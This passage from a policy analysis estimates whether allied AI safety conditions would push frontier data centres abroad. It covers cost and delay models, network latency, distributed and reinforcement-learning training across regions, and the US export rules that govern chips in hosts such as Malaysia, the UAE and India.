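In the default results, the UAE ranks first, 3.5% ahead of the United States. Finland and Canada follow, India is fifth and Germany is last. The order mostly follows how quickly projects start operating. A typical project takes 22 months from approval to first operation in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. An extra year's delay would drop the United States to fifth, behind India, so India's disadvantage relative to the United States must be smaller than the $543 million per 100 MW that the delay would cost. Finland and Canada would probably be members of an allied coalition, so the UAE and India are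 the main alternatives for a company trying to avoid the conditions.

The ranking is fragile, however. Phillips-Robins and colleagues have only moderate-to-low confidence in their timelines outside the United States, and their figure for grid-connected sites in India relies mainly on two projects by one operator. They also measure time only from when a project has its main permits, so their timelines would leave out an earlier government review, even though it would delay the opening as much as a later one.

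The assumption about revenue is a bigger weakness. The model gives every country the same revenue, but when the same team compared cloud prices for an older generation of Nvidia chips, prices in most countries fell within a 10% band and South Korea's were 23% higher. A 2% difference in revenue would cancel the UAE's lead. The starting price of $10 per chip-hour may also be too high, since it is just below the lowest advertised on-demand price in May 2026 and large customers on long contracts usually pay less. Saudi Arabia and Malaysia, two of the most likely destinations for leakage, are not among the ten countries.

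In the first half of 2026, with no coalition or conditions in place, 78% of new AI compute went to the United States, even though the model values a site in the UAE 3.5% more highly. Either the UAE cannot take much more compute, or companies see extra costs there of at least $350 million per 100 MW that the model leaves out, such as export licensing or the risk of attack. The cost of delay is therefore more useful than the ranking for estimating leakage. It compares the same site with and without a delay, so most of the errors about foreign countries cancel out.

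### The break-even delay for a one-gigawatt site

A frontier campus is now closer to 1 GW than to 100 MW. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say that the analysis is similar at that size because most costs grow with the number of chips, so the figures here are simply ten times theirs. The site is worth about $100 billion, and each month of delay costs about $0.6 billion for the first six months. Over a full year the average is closer to $0.45 billion a month. (The drop is partly an artefact. The model discounts by whole years, so one more month of delay can push the chip purchases into the next year and make the delay look cheaper.)

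No published estimate appears to exist of what light, medium or strict conditions would cost an operator, so the annual bills below are assumptions. Five million dollars would pay for about twenty compliance staff at $250,000 each. The medium bill of $100 million allows for guards, vetting, secure equipment and regular inspections, and the strict bill adds $50 million for safety cases and technical monitoring. To compare a yearly bill with a one-off delay, it has to become a lump sum. Twelve annual payments of B, discounted at 6%, are worth

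B × (1 − 1.06<sup>−12</sup>) ÷ 0.06 ≈ 8.4 × B

Including the terminal value would raise the multiple and tax relief would lower it, so 8.4 is good enough for this purpose.

In the model's default results, building in the UAE instead of the United States has no extra cost, which would mean that every company should already have moved. A more cautious figure comes from a scenario in which a short war with Iran delays Emirati projects by six months and raises their costs. In that scenario, the UAE is 1.7% behind the United States, or $1.7 billion for a 1 GW site. The upper limit for India's extra cost is $5.4 billion. The last two columns show how long a delay the company would accept before moving became worthwhile.

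| Conditions | Assumed annual bill | Lump sum | Same cost as a delay of | Break-even delay, UAE | Break-even delay, India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | $5 million | $0.04 billion | 2 days | 2.8 months | 11.8 months |
| Medium | $100 million | $0.84 billion | 6 weeks | 1.5 months | 9.3 months |
| Strict | $150 million | $1.26 billion | 9 weeks | 0.7 months | 7.9 months |

Under medium conditions, a company would lose $5.4 billion by moving to India and $0.84 billion in compliance costs by staying, so moving makes financial sense only if delay would cost it more than $4.56 billion. Six months of delay cost $3.53 billion and twelve cost $5.43 billion. Linear interpolation between these figures gives a break-even delay of 9.3 months.

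Whether the conditions would cause such delays is a separate assumption. Suppose that light conditions cause no delay, medium conditions delay the opening by three months while inspectors accredit the site, and strict conditions delay it by six months. The total costs are then $0.04 billion, $2.6 billion and $4.8 billion. Light conditions would not move the site. Medium or strict conditions would move it to the UAE but not to India, though strict conditions would cost almost enough to move it to India.

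These results are only as reliable as the modelled cost gaps between countries. If India's tax holiday saved a 1 GW site $5 billion, it would remove most of India's disadvantage, and the medium bill could be enough to make a company build there even without any delay. If the costs that keep companies out of the UAE today added $5 billion to the modelled gap, even strict conditions would not push the site there.

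All of this assumes that the United States is a member. If it were outside, the alternative for a British project would be Texas, where the typical site opens ten months sooner. A company free to choose between the two would probably have gone to Texas already. The projects that remain in Britain are likely to have a reason the model leaves out, such as customers who want their data kept there, and that reason would also keep some of them in Britain under new conditions. Companies might then respond to conditions by shrinking or canceling such projects more often than by moving them.

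### Why delay and surprise matter more than paperwork

In this example, delay accounts for about two-thirds of the cost of the medium conditions and three-quarters of the cost of the strict ones, even with bills of $100 million a year or more. Paperwork alone would move a site to the UAE only if it cost about $200 million a year. Even if the bill for the light conditions were ten times the assumed figure, it would be no more than the cost of a three-week delay.

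A review only causes this kind of loss if the site has to wait for it. An American campus takes about two years to build, so a six-month inspection process during construction need not delay it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that construction and air-quality permitting went ahead in parallel at the Amazon and Anthropic campus in Indiana, and that nearly 500 MW was running within 18 months. A six-month review that began when the building was finished would cost $3.5 billion at a 1 GW site.

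Uncertainty about how long a review will take adds a further cost that the Carnegie figures do not show directly. On those figures, a review that always takes three months costs the same on average as one that is equally likely to take no time or six months. But a company that knows about a delay in advance can order its chips later and keep its money in the meantime, and each month of delay costs it about $0.6 billion. If the delay comes as a surprise after the chips have arrived, they sit idle while newer models overtake them. Each month of delay could then cost close to a full month's revenue, which is nearly $2 billion for a newly opened 1 GW site, or more than three times as much. Companies now usually take delivery at the end of construction, which limits the loss, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect that fixed delivery schedules may make idle chips more common.

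A power to stop training runs could be very expensive here. The strict conditions in the example cost $4.8 billion, only $0.6 billion less than India's disadvantage of $5.4 billion. If the whole site stood idle for one month early in its life, the result would reverse. The loss would be much smaller if the operator could switch the chips to inference while it waited, so the cost of a stop order depends on how much of the site it covers and whether there is other work for the chips. A company would also weight the loss by its probability, so a one-in-ten chance of losing that month would add only $0.2 billion.

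A company can plan around a demanding security standard with a published test and a fixed date. If the test is still unwritten, the company can only guess when its data center will open, and lenders will charge more for that risk.

### Why existing sites stay

Once a data centre is running, the company cannot recover the money it spent on the building by leaving, and the opening delay has already passed. The left side of the test then includes only the annual bill and the risk of future stoppages, and the right side is the cost of a second building.

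A data center costs about $30 billion per gigawatt, and 20% to 30% of that goes to everything except computing equipment, so a new one-gigawatt shell with power and cooling would cost $6 billion to $9 billion. If the move took the chips out of service for three months (an optimistic guess, and only possible if the new building were ready), the company could lose up to $6 billion more in revenue. The total could reach $12 billion to $15 billion, compared with $1.3 billion over twelve years for strict compliance. Moving would save the company money only if the regulator would otherwise shut the whole site for more than five months, though the company might recover part of the cost by selling the old building.

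Existing sites could still lose compute over time, though. In the model, operators replace chips, the most expensive part of a data centre, every four years, and each replacement is a chance to reconsider where to put them. The old site keeps its building and grid connection, which are large advantages when power is scarce. But an operator that disliked the conditions could install its next generation of chips elsewhere and let the old site shrink over several years.

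### The regulatory flight argument and its critics

Companies and some researchers argue that regulation drives AI development abroad. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), a study of why organisations abandon AI systems, uses the term "regulatory flight" for organisations' decisions not to develop a technology in regions with stricter rules. It also discusses systems that nobody builds anywhere because the law is too demanding or too unclear. Only projects that move elsewhere count as leakage.

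In its best-known warning on the subject, a March 2025 submission to the White House science office, OpenAI (2025) said that China benefits from "regulatory arbitrage" created by American state laws, because states can enforce those laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. This argument about unequal burdens on competitors is narrower than its critics suggest. The submission contains no prediction that American laboratories will build elsewhere.

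OpenAI's submission to the British government a few weeks later came closer to a threat of relocation. OpenAI argued for a broad copyright exception for AI training and said that investment in AI infrastructure is only possible where the law clearly supports research and development. It added that companies choose where to train models partly on regulatory clarity and ease of compliance. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the outcome, and its claim about investment is overstated, since companies do build in countries with unsettled law.

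*Permission to Learn*, by the British think tank Onward, comes closer to evidence. Onward argues that uncertainty over British copyright law leads developers to train in the United States, Japan and Singapore, and Stability AI, a London company, says it trains entirely outside the country. The absence of other prominent models from Britain is weak evidence of copyright's effect, because industrial electricity there costs about three times as much as in the United States and sites take longer to open. Stability AI's choice is stronger evidence. But a company that trains abroad can rent existing machines, so the choice shows how easily a training run can move and much less about where a company would build a campus. Copyright is also an unusual rule because it can make training itself unlawful, not just more expensive.

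Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, gives the fullest reply. Abiri uses the term "low drag assumption" for the belief that safety oversight seriously slows AI, and argues that this belief is mostly false because clear rules reduce uncertainty and a predictable review can be faster than case-by-case enforcement. Abiri's examples include a British scheme that let financial firms test products under supervision and cut authorisation times by 40%, and American drug reviews, whose median length fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. Abiri also cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who blames Europe's technology gap mainly on shallow capital markets, bankruptcy law, immigration policy and rigid labour markets. The Carnegie timelines fit that explanation reasonably well. Germany comes last largely because its sites take so long to open, in large part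 because the grid is congested.

The worked figures support Abiri on both light conditions and the design of rules. Light conditions that cost $0.04 billion would add only 0.04% to the cost of a $100 billion site, so a company's threat to leave over them would not be credible. The design of rules matters more because delay is expensive. A delay of 17 months, the difference between the old drug reviews and the new ones, would cost about $8 billion at a 1 GW site, which is more than the cost difference between the United States and India.

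But the same example shows that oversight can be expensive. Even the improved review, at nearly ten months, would cost the site about $4.8 billion if nothing could open until it ended. According to Abiri, Baidu's chatbot waited roughly six months for a Chinese security assessment, although most leading models later cleared the process within weeks. Abiri also concedes that badly designed rules do harm, and mentions an American banking law that raised the sector's costs by more than $50 billion a year. None of these cases concerns where data centres are located. Firms that volunteer for a supervised trial may also be unusually promising, which would make the trial look more beneficial than it is.

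In terms of the siting test, the two sides are mostly discussing different rules. The warnings that companies will build elsewhere are plausible for conditions that could unpredictably delay a finished building's first revenue by months. Abiri's reply is right about reporting, customer checks and inspections that run alongside construction. Neither side cites a company that moved a planned frontier campus because of safety rules.

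### Gulf capital and American opposition

Companies have strong reasons to build abroad that are unrelated to allied conditions, including access to money. Several frontier developers depend on private investors, and Brookings notes that the UAE and Saudi Arabia have invested in AI infrastructure through state-owned funds. Companies were already making deals in both countries before Trump's second term. Transformer, an AI news publication, described a rush that included a $1.5 billion investment agreement between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 and a $5.3 billion Amazon commitment in Saudi Arabia.

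Cheap capital can outweigh compliance costs. If a Gulf fund financed a $30 billion campus at one percentage point below the market rate, the developer would save about $300 million in the first year, three times the assumed bill for medium conditions. But the saving would change where the campus is built only if the fund insisted on a Gulf location. MGX, an Emirati state-backed investor, is also behind a data centre venture in France worth more than $30 billion, Phillips-Robins and colleagues report. Governments can also discourage companies from building abroad. According to Transformer, OpenAI's Sam Altman reportedly discussed building in the UAE and turned to American sites after officials in Washington raised concerns.

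AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*, a September 2026 analysis from a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states, finds that pressures at home, including local opposition, are leading American companies to explore building data centres abroad, and that Saudi Arabia and the UAE are competing for the business. It cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area. In a separate Annenberg survey, local opposition rose from 49% to 61% in four months. Brookings reports that some counties already have moratoriums in force and that statewide ones are advancing in some legislatures with bipartisan support. New limits on foreign grid equipment may slow construction further, since imports met 71% of American demand for large transformers in 2023.

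So far, developers have mostly responded to local opposition by choosing friendlier states. This gets harder as opposition spreads, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues note proposed bans even in Georgia and Oklahoma, which used to welcome data centres. A campus that goes abroad because a county refused it, or because an Emirati fund paid for it, belongs in the baseline and is not leakage.

In practice the causes combine, and the leakage rate can then be misleading about how much each one contributed. Suppose that local opposition delays a 1 GW site in Virginia by nine months, at a cost of $4.5 billion. That is less than India's disadvantage of $5.4 billion, so the company stays. Medium conditions then add three more months and $100 million a year, which brings the total to $6.3 billion, and the company leaves for India. The whole gigawatt counts as leakage caused by the conditions, even though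 local opposition accounted for $4.5 billion of the $6.3 billion. If local opposition alone had delayed the site by 13 months, the company would have left anyway, and the same conditions would have caused no leakage.

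## Which AI work can run far from its users and developers

How well a gigawatt in India or the UAE can replace one in Virginia depends on the type of AI work, although the cost comparison treated them as interchangeable. Pretraining builds a new model by having it predict vast amounts of text and other data. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many attempts at a task, software scores them, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Research experiments are mostly smaller runs in which developers test ideas. Inference for users ranges from chat to software agents.

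| Work | What must be close together | What can be far away |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The chips that train one copy of the model | Users and developers, and sometimes other training sites |
| Reinforcement learning | The chips that update the model | The chips that generate the attempts |
| Research experiments | The chips within each experiment | Researchers, if they have secure access |
| Inference for users | The chips that run one copy of the model and, for a few uses, the user | Most users |

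### Delay in optical fibre

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so the least possible round trip is

round-trip delay in milliseconds = 2 × distance in km ÷ 200

The shortest path over the globe from Abu Dhabi to northern Virginia is about 11,400 km, which light in optical fiber would take 114 milliseconds (ms) to travel both ways. The path from Johor to San Francisco is about 13,600 km, or 136 ms.

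Cables take detours, so real round trips take longer than the minimum for the distance. The software developer Commonware reports a round trip of 163 ms between Amazon's cloud regions in Montreal and Bahrain, about 1.6 times the minimum. At the same ratio, a round trip between Abu Dhabi and Virginia would take roughly 180 ms. Pacific routes can be more direct. Microsoft's *Azure network latency* lists a median of 142 ms between New South Wales and California, 1.2 times the minimum. For Singapore, which is next to Johor, a sample result in Microsoft's *Azure Virtual Desktop Experience Estimator* shows 189 ms, apparently from the western United States.

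A written answer takes much longer than the 180 ms round trip between Singapore and California. A model that produces 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second takes ten seconds to write a 500-token answer, and because the text streams continuously, the user waits the extra 180 ms only once. Models that reason before answering can take minutes. Even an agent in Singapore that has to consult a computer in California 1,000 times would lose only about three minutes, on a job that might last hours.

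Live voice is harder to run far from its users. People usually leave about 200 ms between turns in a conversation, so a 180 ms network delay uses up nearly the whole pause before the model starts computing. Live translation, suggestions that appear as someone types, and remote control of robots have similar limits. Brookings describes inference in general as sensitive to delay, which seems too broad because much of it produces text or code.

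Work that is sensitive to delay has to run in the same region as its users, but it can run in another country. A limit of 50 ms allows a distance of 5,000 km over a straight fibre, or about 3,000 km if the fibre detours as much as the Montreal–Bahrain route. A voice assistant for Singapore would work just as well from Johor, in Malaysia, so delay would not stop leakage to a neighbouring country.

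### Copying a finished model

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up about 2 terabytes. At 100 gigabits per second (Gbps), the time to copy it is

2 × 10<sup>12</sup> bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10<sup>11</sup> bits per second = 160 seconds

At 1 Gbps the copy would take about four and a half hours, still far less than the months spent on training. A company can therefore train a model in one country and run it in another, so conditions that apply only to training would not necessarily drive inference out of a member country.

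Submarine cables have plenty of capacity for this. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* gives the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable, as 200 terabits per second. The copy would use 0.05% of that for under three minutes.

When a cable fails, traffic can usually take a longer route. In February 2025 the network-monitoring company Kentik saw the delay between Johannesburg and Dubai jump from 100 to 253 ms, apparently because several South African cloud sites had lost a direct route east, though Kentik knew of no confirmed cable fault. When cables were cut in the Red Sea that September, Microsoft warned of longer delays for cloud traffic through the Middle East. An extra 150 ms would disrupt a voice call but make no difference to a batch of research experiments. Losing a cable is more serious for a host with few independent routes, because the remaining cables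 may not have enough capacity for all the traffic.

### Why a pretraining run prefers one site

In ordinary pretraining, groups of chips each process part of a large batch of data and calculate a gradient, a list of the small changes to the parameters that would improve the model. All the groups then average their gradients before any of them starts the next batch, so one slow or broken machine can delay the rest. Within a group, chips split the calculations for individual layers and exchange results far too often to work over a long-distance link. Companies that split a run between sites therefore usually divide the data and keep a full copy of the model at each site.

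Epoch AI explored how widely a training run could be spread, using a hypothetical 10 GW run across 23 sites near existing gas power plants in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 km of dedicated fibre. The model has 72 trillion parameters, far more than any known model, and trains for about 100 days. Each batch takes about 4.8 seconds, and Epoch AI allowed at most 250 ms after each one for the sites to synchronise, which would lengthen the run by at most five days.

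Synchronising takes about 220 ms. Signals need 24 ms to cross the network, and the gradients, about 1.15 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits at 16 bits per parameter, take about 190 ms to send over links of 6 petabits (6,000 terabits) per second. Epoch AI put the cost of the network at $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of constructing the data centres.

Splitting the same run across an ocean is harder, mainly because of the capacity the link would need. If half of the chips were in Virginia and half in Abu Dhabi, the link would need the capacity of thirty MAREA cables. Even a one-trillion-parameter model on the same schedule would need about 83 Tbps, or two-fifths of a MAREA cable. Delay is a smaller problem. Synchronisation would take about 190 + 180 = 370 ms, which is 8% of the time for each batch and would add at most eight days to the run.

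Companies already train AI models across sites within one country. Microsoft has linked data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* puts roughly 700 miles apart. In the company's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a Microsoft manager describes them as a network that supports a single job. The Atlanta site has an estimated 769,000 H100-equivalents. Google DeepMind has also trained models across several campuses, according to Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training*.

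Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer a single campus when they can get enough power for one. Long links add points of failure, and each site needs its own permits. A future training method might also need more communication than long links can carry.

Linking data centers at different sites can either reduce leakage or increase it. In the United States, requests to connect more than 200 MW to the grid take over 55 months to process, so a developer that can combine several smaller sites has less reason to go abroad for one large block of power. But linking also makes a modest site in a non-member country useful for a frontier training run, if the cables can carry the traffic.

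### Methods that need less communication

DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, greatly reduces that traffic. Each site starts from the same parameters and trains alone for H steps. The sites then compare where they started with where they ended up:

Δ = average over all sites of (θ<sub>start</sub> − θ<sub>site</sub>)

Here θ<sub>start</sub> is the shared set of parameters and θ<sub>site</sub> is one site's copy after its H steps. A second optimisation procedure uses Δ to update the shared parameters, and the cycle repeats. Since the sites communicate once every H steps instead of every step, total traffic falls by a factor of H. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends fragments of the model at different times, which also lowers peak traffic. It needs only 4 bits per value sent.

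Both versions still make fast sites wait for slow ones. The 2026 successor removes most of that waiting because a central synchroniser merges the updates that have arrived and lets late sites catch up afterwards. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 Gbps, more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 Gbps, compared with 198 Gbps for ordinary training. Average benchmark accuracy was 64.1%, compared with 64.4% for ordinary training.

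The gain in resilience may matter as much to a company considering several countries. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations of training on 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year. With the chips in eight separate groups, the cluster spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary training that could continue on fewer chips after a failure and expand again later.

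Applied to Epoch AI's enormous model, these methods would change the picture for ocean cables. If the sites exchanged updates every 24 steps, as in Google's tests, at 4 bits per value, the average traffic in each direction would be

72 × 10<sup>12</sup> values × 4 bits ÷ (24 × 4.8 seconds) ≈ 2.5 Tbps

That is 1/2,400 of 6 petabits per second, and just over 1% of MAREA's capacity. Synchronising less often cuts the rate by a factor of 24, sending fewer bits by a factor of 4, and spreading the transfer over the whole interval by a factor of 25. At that rate, a training run split between Virginia and Abu Dhabi would be plausible if the model still learned as well.

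Nobody has published evidence that it would at that size. Douillard, Rush and colleagues matched ordinary training on models of up to 9 billion parameters, and 72 trillion is 8,000 times larger, though they report that their method compares more favourably as models grow. Slow links can also still waste most of the chips' time. In *GeoMesh*, Shin, Park and colleagues (2026) ran the original DiLoCo on four chips joined by links of less than 1 Gbps, and the chips spent 65.8% of their time synchronising even though the model had only 150 million parameters. When they instead sent little more than the direction of each change, using one bit per value, training reached the same quality in about a third of the time.

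Brief cable failures look tolerable. In a simulation in *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy 2026), missing 2% of the exchanges had no clear effect on the final result, but long outages that blocked about a quarter of them raised the model's error by 16%. The simulated network had only 22,000 parameters, so the exact thresholds are a poor guide to how a frontier model would respond.

### Reinforcement learning over ordinary links

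Reinforcement learning is much easier to spread out than pretraining. One group of chips, the trainer, updates the model and needs a dense, fast network. Other groups run copies of the model to generate attempts, which is ordinary inference, and don't need to communicate with one another. The attempts they send back to the trainer are small. Keeping the copies up to date is the difficult part, because the trainer produces new parameters at every step.

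*AuroraRL* (Ruan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem on a model of 8 billion parameters. The model's 16 gigabytes took 1.3 seconds to send at 100 Gbps but 128 seconds at 1 Gbps, while the distant chips needed only 45 seconds to generate a round of attempts. But each training step changed only about 1% of the parameters, because the copies store them at 16-bit precision and most of reinforcement learning's adjustments are too small to change the stored value. Sending only the changed values made each update 79 times smaller without losing any information. Across up to four regions in North America, Europe and Asia-Pacific, training ran within 9% of the speed of an ideal single site.

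Other groups have found the same pattern, including at close to frontier size. In *AReaL-DTE*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reduced updates for a 30-billion-parameter model from 44.5 gigabytes to less than 3. Cursor, which makes coding software, used the method on a 1.04-trillion-parameter model. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes chips in three regions, with attempts generated in both the United States and Europe. Fireworks AI, which ran the inference for Cursor, gives an example in *Frontier RL is cheaper than you think* in which the average update shrinks from 1,024 to about 20 gibibytes, which takes about 17 seconds to send at 10 Gbps. Fireworks AI sells this service and so has an interest in the conclusion, but the academic results agree with it.

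Distance still delays updates. Fireworks AI says a new version of the model takes a few minutes to reach every cluster in the world. In the meantime, the copies generate attempts with a slightly outdated model, so the training method has to tolerate the lag.

A site that appears to do only inference may be doing a large part of a model's training. In *ROSE* (2026), the same chips serve users and, when demand is low, generate attempts for reinforcement learning. A condition that applied only to the site with the trainer would miss that work, and separate leakage rates for training and inference would misclassify it as inference. The coalition's members would have to decide whether generating attempts counts as training.

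### How much frontier compute delay ties to a place

Evidence on the split between training and inference is poor and partly contradictory. Brookings cites a 2026 report in which the International Energy Agency says AI's energy use has "shifted decisively from training to inference". In McKinsey's modelling from December 2025, inference overtakes training only in 2027. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by the Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI, apparently found the direction of change unclear, since more demand from users might also lead laboratories to train larger models.

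The first two estimates cover the whole industry, but frontier developers probably spend a larger share on training and research. The five best-resourced laboratories together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Much of the rest goes to jobs such as ranking posts and adverts, which are nearly all inference.

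Any rough estimate of how much frontier compute must be near users has to rest on assumptions. If inference for users takes 40% to 60% of frontier compute, and 10% to 25% of that inference serves voice and other uses that need a fast response, then between 0.4 × 0.10 = 4% and 0.6 × 0.25 = 15% of frontier compute must be in the users' region. For OpenAI, which had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, that would have been roughly 80 to 290 MW. Delay to users would not limit where the remaining 85% or more could run. Pretraining needs its chips near one another, but any country with a large enough site can provide that.

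### Data law and secure access

Data-residency rules restrict where companies may store or process certain data. They constrain location more than delay does, because a customer can tolerate 180 ms but can't waive the law. The European Union, for example, allows personal data to leave only under legal safeguards, and governments, banks and hospitals often insist on local processing in their contracts. Because these rules depend on borders, not distance, a bank in Singapore that must keep its records in the country cannot use a data centre in Johor, however fast the link.

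Data residency rules mostly affect inference, because customers' prompts and documents contain the protected data. They affect pretraining on public web pages less, and reinforcement learning on invented coding problems hardly at all. They therefore do little to stop the training runs that strict conditions are meant to cover from moving abroad. Residency rules in non-member countries also draw compute there. India has required companies to store payment data in the country since 2018, and a data centre built there for that reason belongs in the baseline.

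The developer's need for secure access is the main limit on how far away training and research can run. Researchers can start an experiment from another continent and read the results the next morning, but the site must hold unreleased models and code that are very valuable to rivals. Brookings warns that a host government may have legal powers to make a company disclose data or change its operations, and it classes inference for research as sensitive work. A company could also lose access to the site in a diplomatic dispute, or the site itself in a war.

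The conflict between low communication costs and security is greatest in reinforcement learning, because every site that generates attempts needs a complete, current copy of the model. In the earlier example, the risk of theft added $1 billion to the cost of one foreign site. Spreading the attempts over three such countries could add nearly $3 billion, while the extra network delay would cost almost nothing. A cautious developer would therefore keep unreleased models in countries it trusts and send only released models abroad, since their theft would cost less. If a non-member host let the developer run its own security and offered credible legal protection, the risk of theft would be a much weaker reason to keep training at home.

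## How US export rules limit the chips other hosts can get

Frontier developers could run most of their work abroad, but only where they can get chips. US export law covers nearly all the best AI chips, so US officials can decide who may fill a data centre with them in Malaysia or the Gulf, and on what terms.

### Why American law covers chips made in Taiwan

Nvidia designs its AI chips in California and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, so a server containing them may reach Malaysia without ever entering the United States. US export law still covers the server through the foreign direct product rule. This rule applies to a foreign-made product if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if the factory that made it relies on essential equipment that is. Almost every advanced chip factory uses American tools, so the rule also covers AI chips designed by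 foreign companies.

US export law still applies after the chips arrive. It covers re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers between companies inside one country. An operator in Johor that sold its servers to another company in Malaysia might need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls.

A host could try to avoid American suppliers by designing its own chip and ordering it from TSMC. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had covered this route by January 2025, when it published *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Chip factories and packaging firms must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise in one of a few permitted ways. In November 2026 BIS removed some of those ways,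 depending on where the chip's designer or the designer's parent company is based, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

US export rules do not give the government physical control over chips. Rainey (2026) notes in *Trump Defends Data Centers, Threatens to Tax Companies That Build Them Outside* that Nvidia processors have turned up in China despite a law against selling them there. Chips already running also need no new permission to keep running. The law has the most force over companies that will need more chips next year, including every frontier developer.

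### From country quotas to separate deals

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), on 15 January 2025, five days before it left office. The rule sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy chips fairly freely, and arms-embargoed countries could buy almost none. Everyone else, including India, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia and the UAE, faced quotas. Each country in this middle group had a general allowance of about 50,000 H100s through 2027. Approved American cloud companies could exceed the allowance, but could put no more than 7% of their AI computing power in any one of these countries.

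Those quotas would have capped leakage. A hyperscaler with 5 GW of AI capacity worldwide could have placed up to roughly 350 MW each in the UAE and Malaysia, whatever conditions it faced at home. The eighteen allies also look much like the probable members of an allied conditions coalition, although the rule was meant to keep advanced AI out of hostile hands.

The quotas never took effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Industry and allied governments had protested against the rule.

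For the next eighteen months, whether a chip export needed a licence depended mainly on its destination. BIS required licences for exports to countries it lists as national-security or missile-technology concerns, and to countries under a US arms embargo. It also required them for exports to companies headquartered in an embargoed country or Macau, wherever they operated. Saudi Arabia, Qatar and, at first, the UAE were on the missile-technology list. Malaysia and India were on none of the three lists, so a Malaysian company could import Nvidia's best chips without a licence.

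BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule in November 2026. This also ended the rule's control on exporting the weights of advanced closed models. A developer that spreads reinforcement learning across several countries can therefore send copies of its model to the Gulf without facing that control.

### The rule of November 2026

The replacement took effect on 19 November 2026, on the day of its publication. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which means that it applies while the public comments on it, in this case until 19 January 2027. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work, according to Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super Intelligence" is the US government's official term for AI under an executive order.)

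*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the bureau considers chips sent there unusually likely to be diverted to other countries. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

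Companies with American headquarters, or an American ultimate parent, do not need this licence as long as the exporter files certain reports. Microsoft can therefore keep shipping chips to its own sites in Johor, while a Malaysian cloud company has to apply. A British or Japanese company also has to apply, because there is no equivalent exclusion for allies. The licence requirement applies to the chips rather than the building, so an American company could apparently still install its own servers in a hall rented from a Malaysian landlord.

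The other part applies worldwide and requires a licence when an exporter knows that chips are going to a data centre that will supply a large amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The embargoed countries include China, Russia and Iran. BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not import a chip could therefore legally rent the same chip in Malaysia.

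The licence requirement starts above 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure that BIS introduced in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). To calculate it, multiply a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 doing 8-bit operations:

TPP = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

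12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

Newer hardware reaches the threshold with fewer chips. A GB200 chip has a TPP of about 40,000, so 300 of them are enough. They would fill just over four cabinets and draw about 0.6 MW.

A cluster of 758 H100s is tiny by frontier standards. Training a model for 100 days at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, the chips would perform about 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, about one-fortieth of the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold often used in proposals for strict conditions. The BIS limit is therefore low enough to cover serious work well short of the frontier.

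BIS adds up the capacity of linked data centres, meaning sites that share resources and balance workloads as a single system, so operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting work between buildings. A data centre that takes on such customers after its chips arrive also needs a licence. One that already served them has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or risk losing access to future chips. Recommender systems, such as those that choose which posts or products to show people, are exempt.

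The worldwide control could inadvertently make leakage easier. If Chinese tenants have to leave data centres in Johor, American companies could use the vacated buildings and grid connections without a licence. A hyperscaler that wanted to avoid allied conditions might then find finished space in Malaysia much sooner than it could build its own. The amount of space freed will depend on how many licences BIS grants, and BIS plans to consider applications case by case.

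### India needs no destination licence

The November rule requires a licence for the five named countries and restores the requirement for the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS's) three groups of concern: national security (D:1), missile technology (D:4) and arms embargoes (D:5). India is not one of the five, and it appears in none of the D groups in BIS's official list, *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*. *Recent Rule Reduces Export License Requirements for India*, by the law firm Wiggin and Dana, confirms that India belongs to A:5, a group of favoured trading partners.

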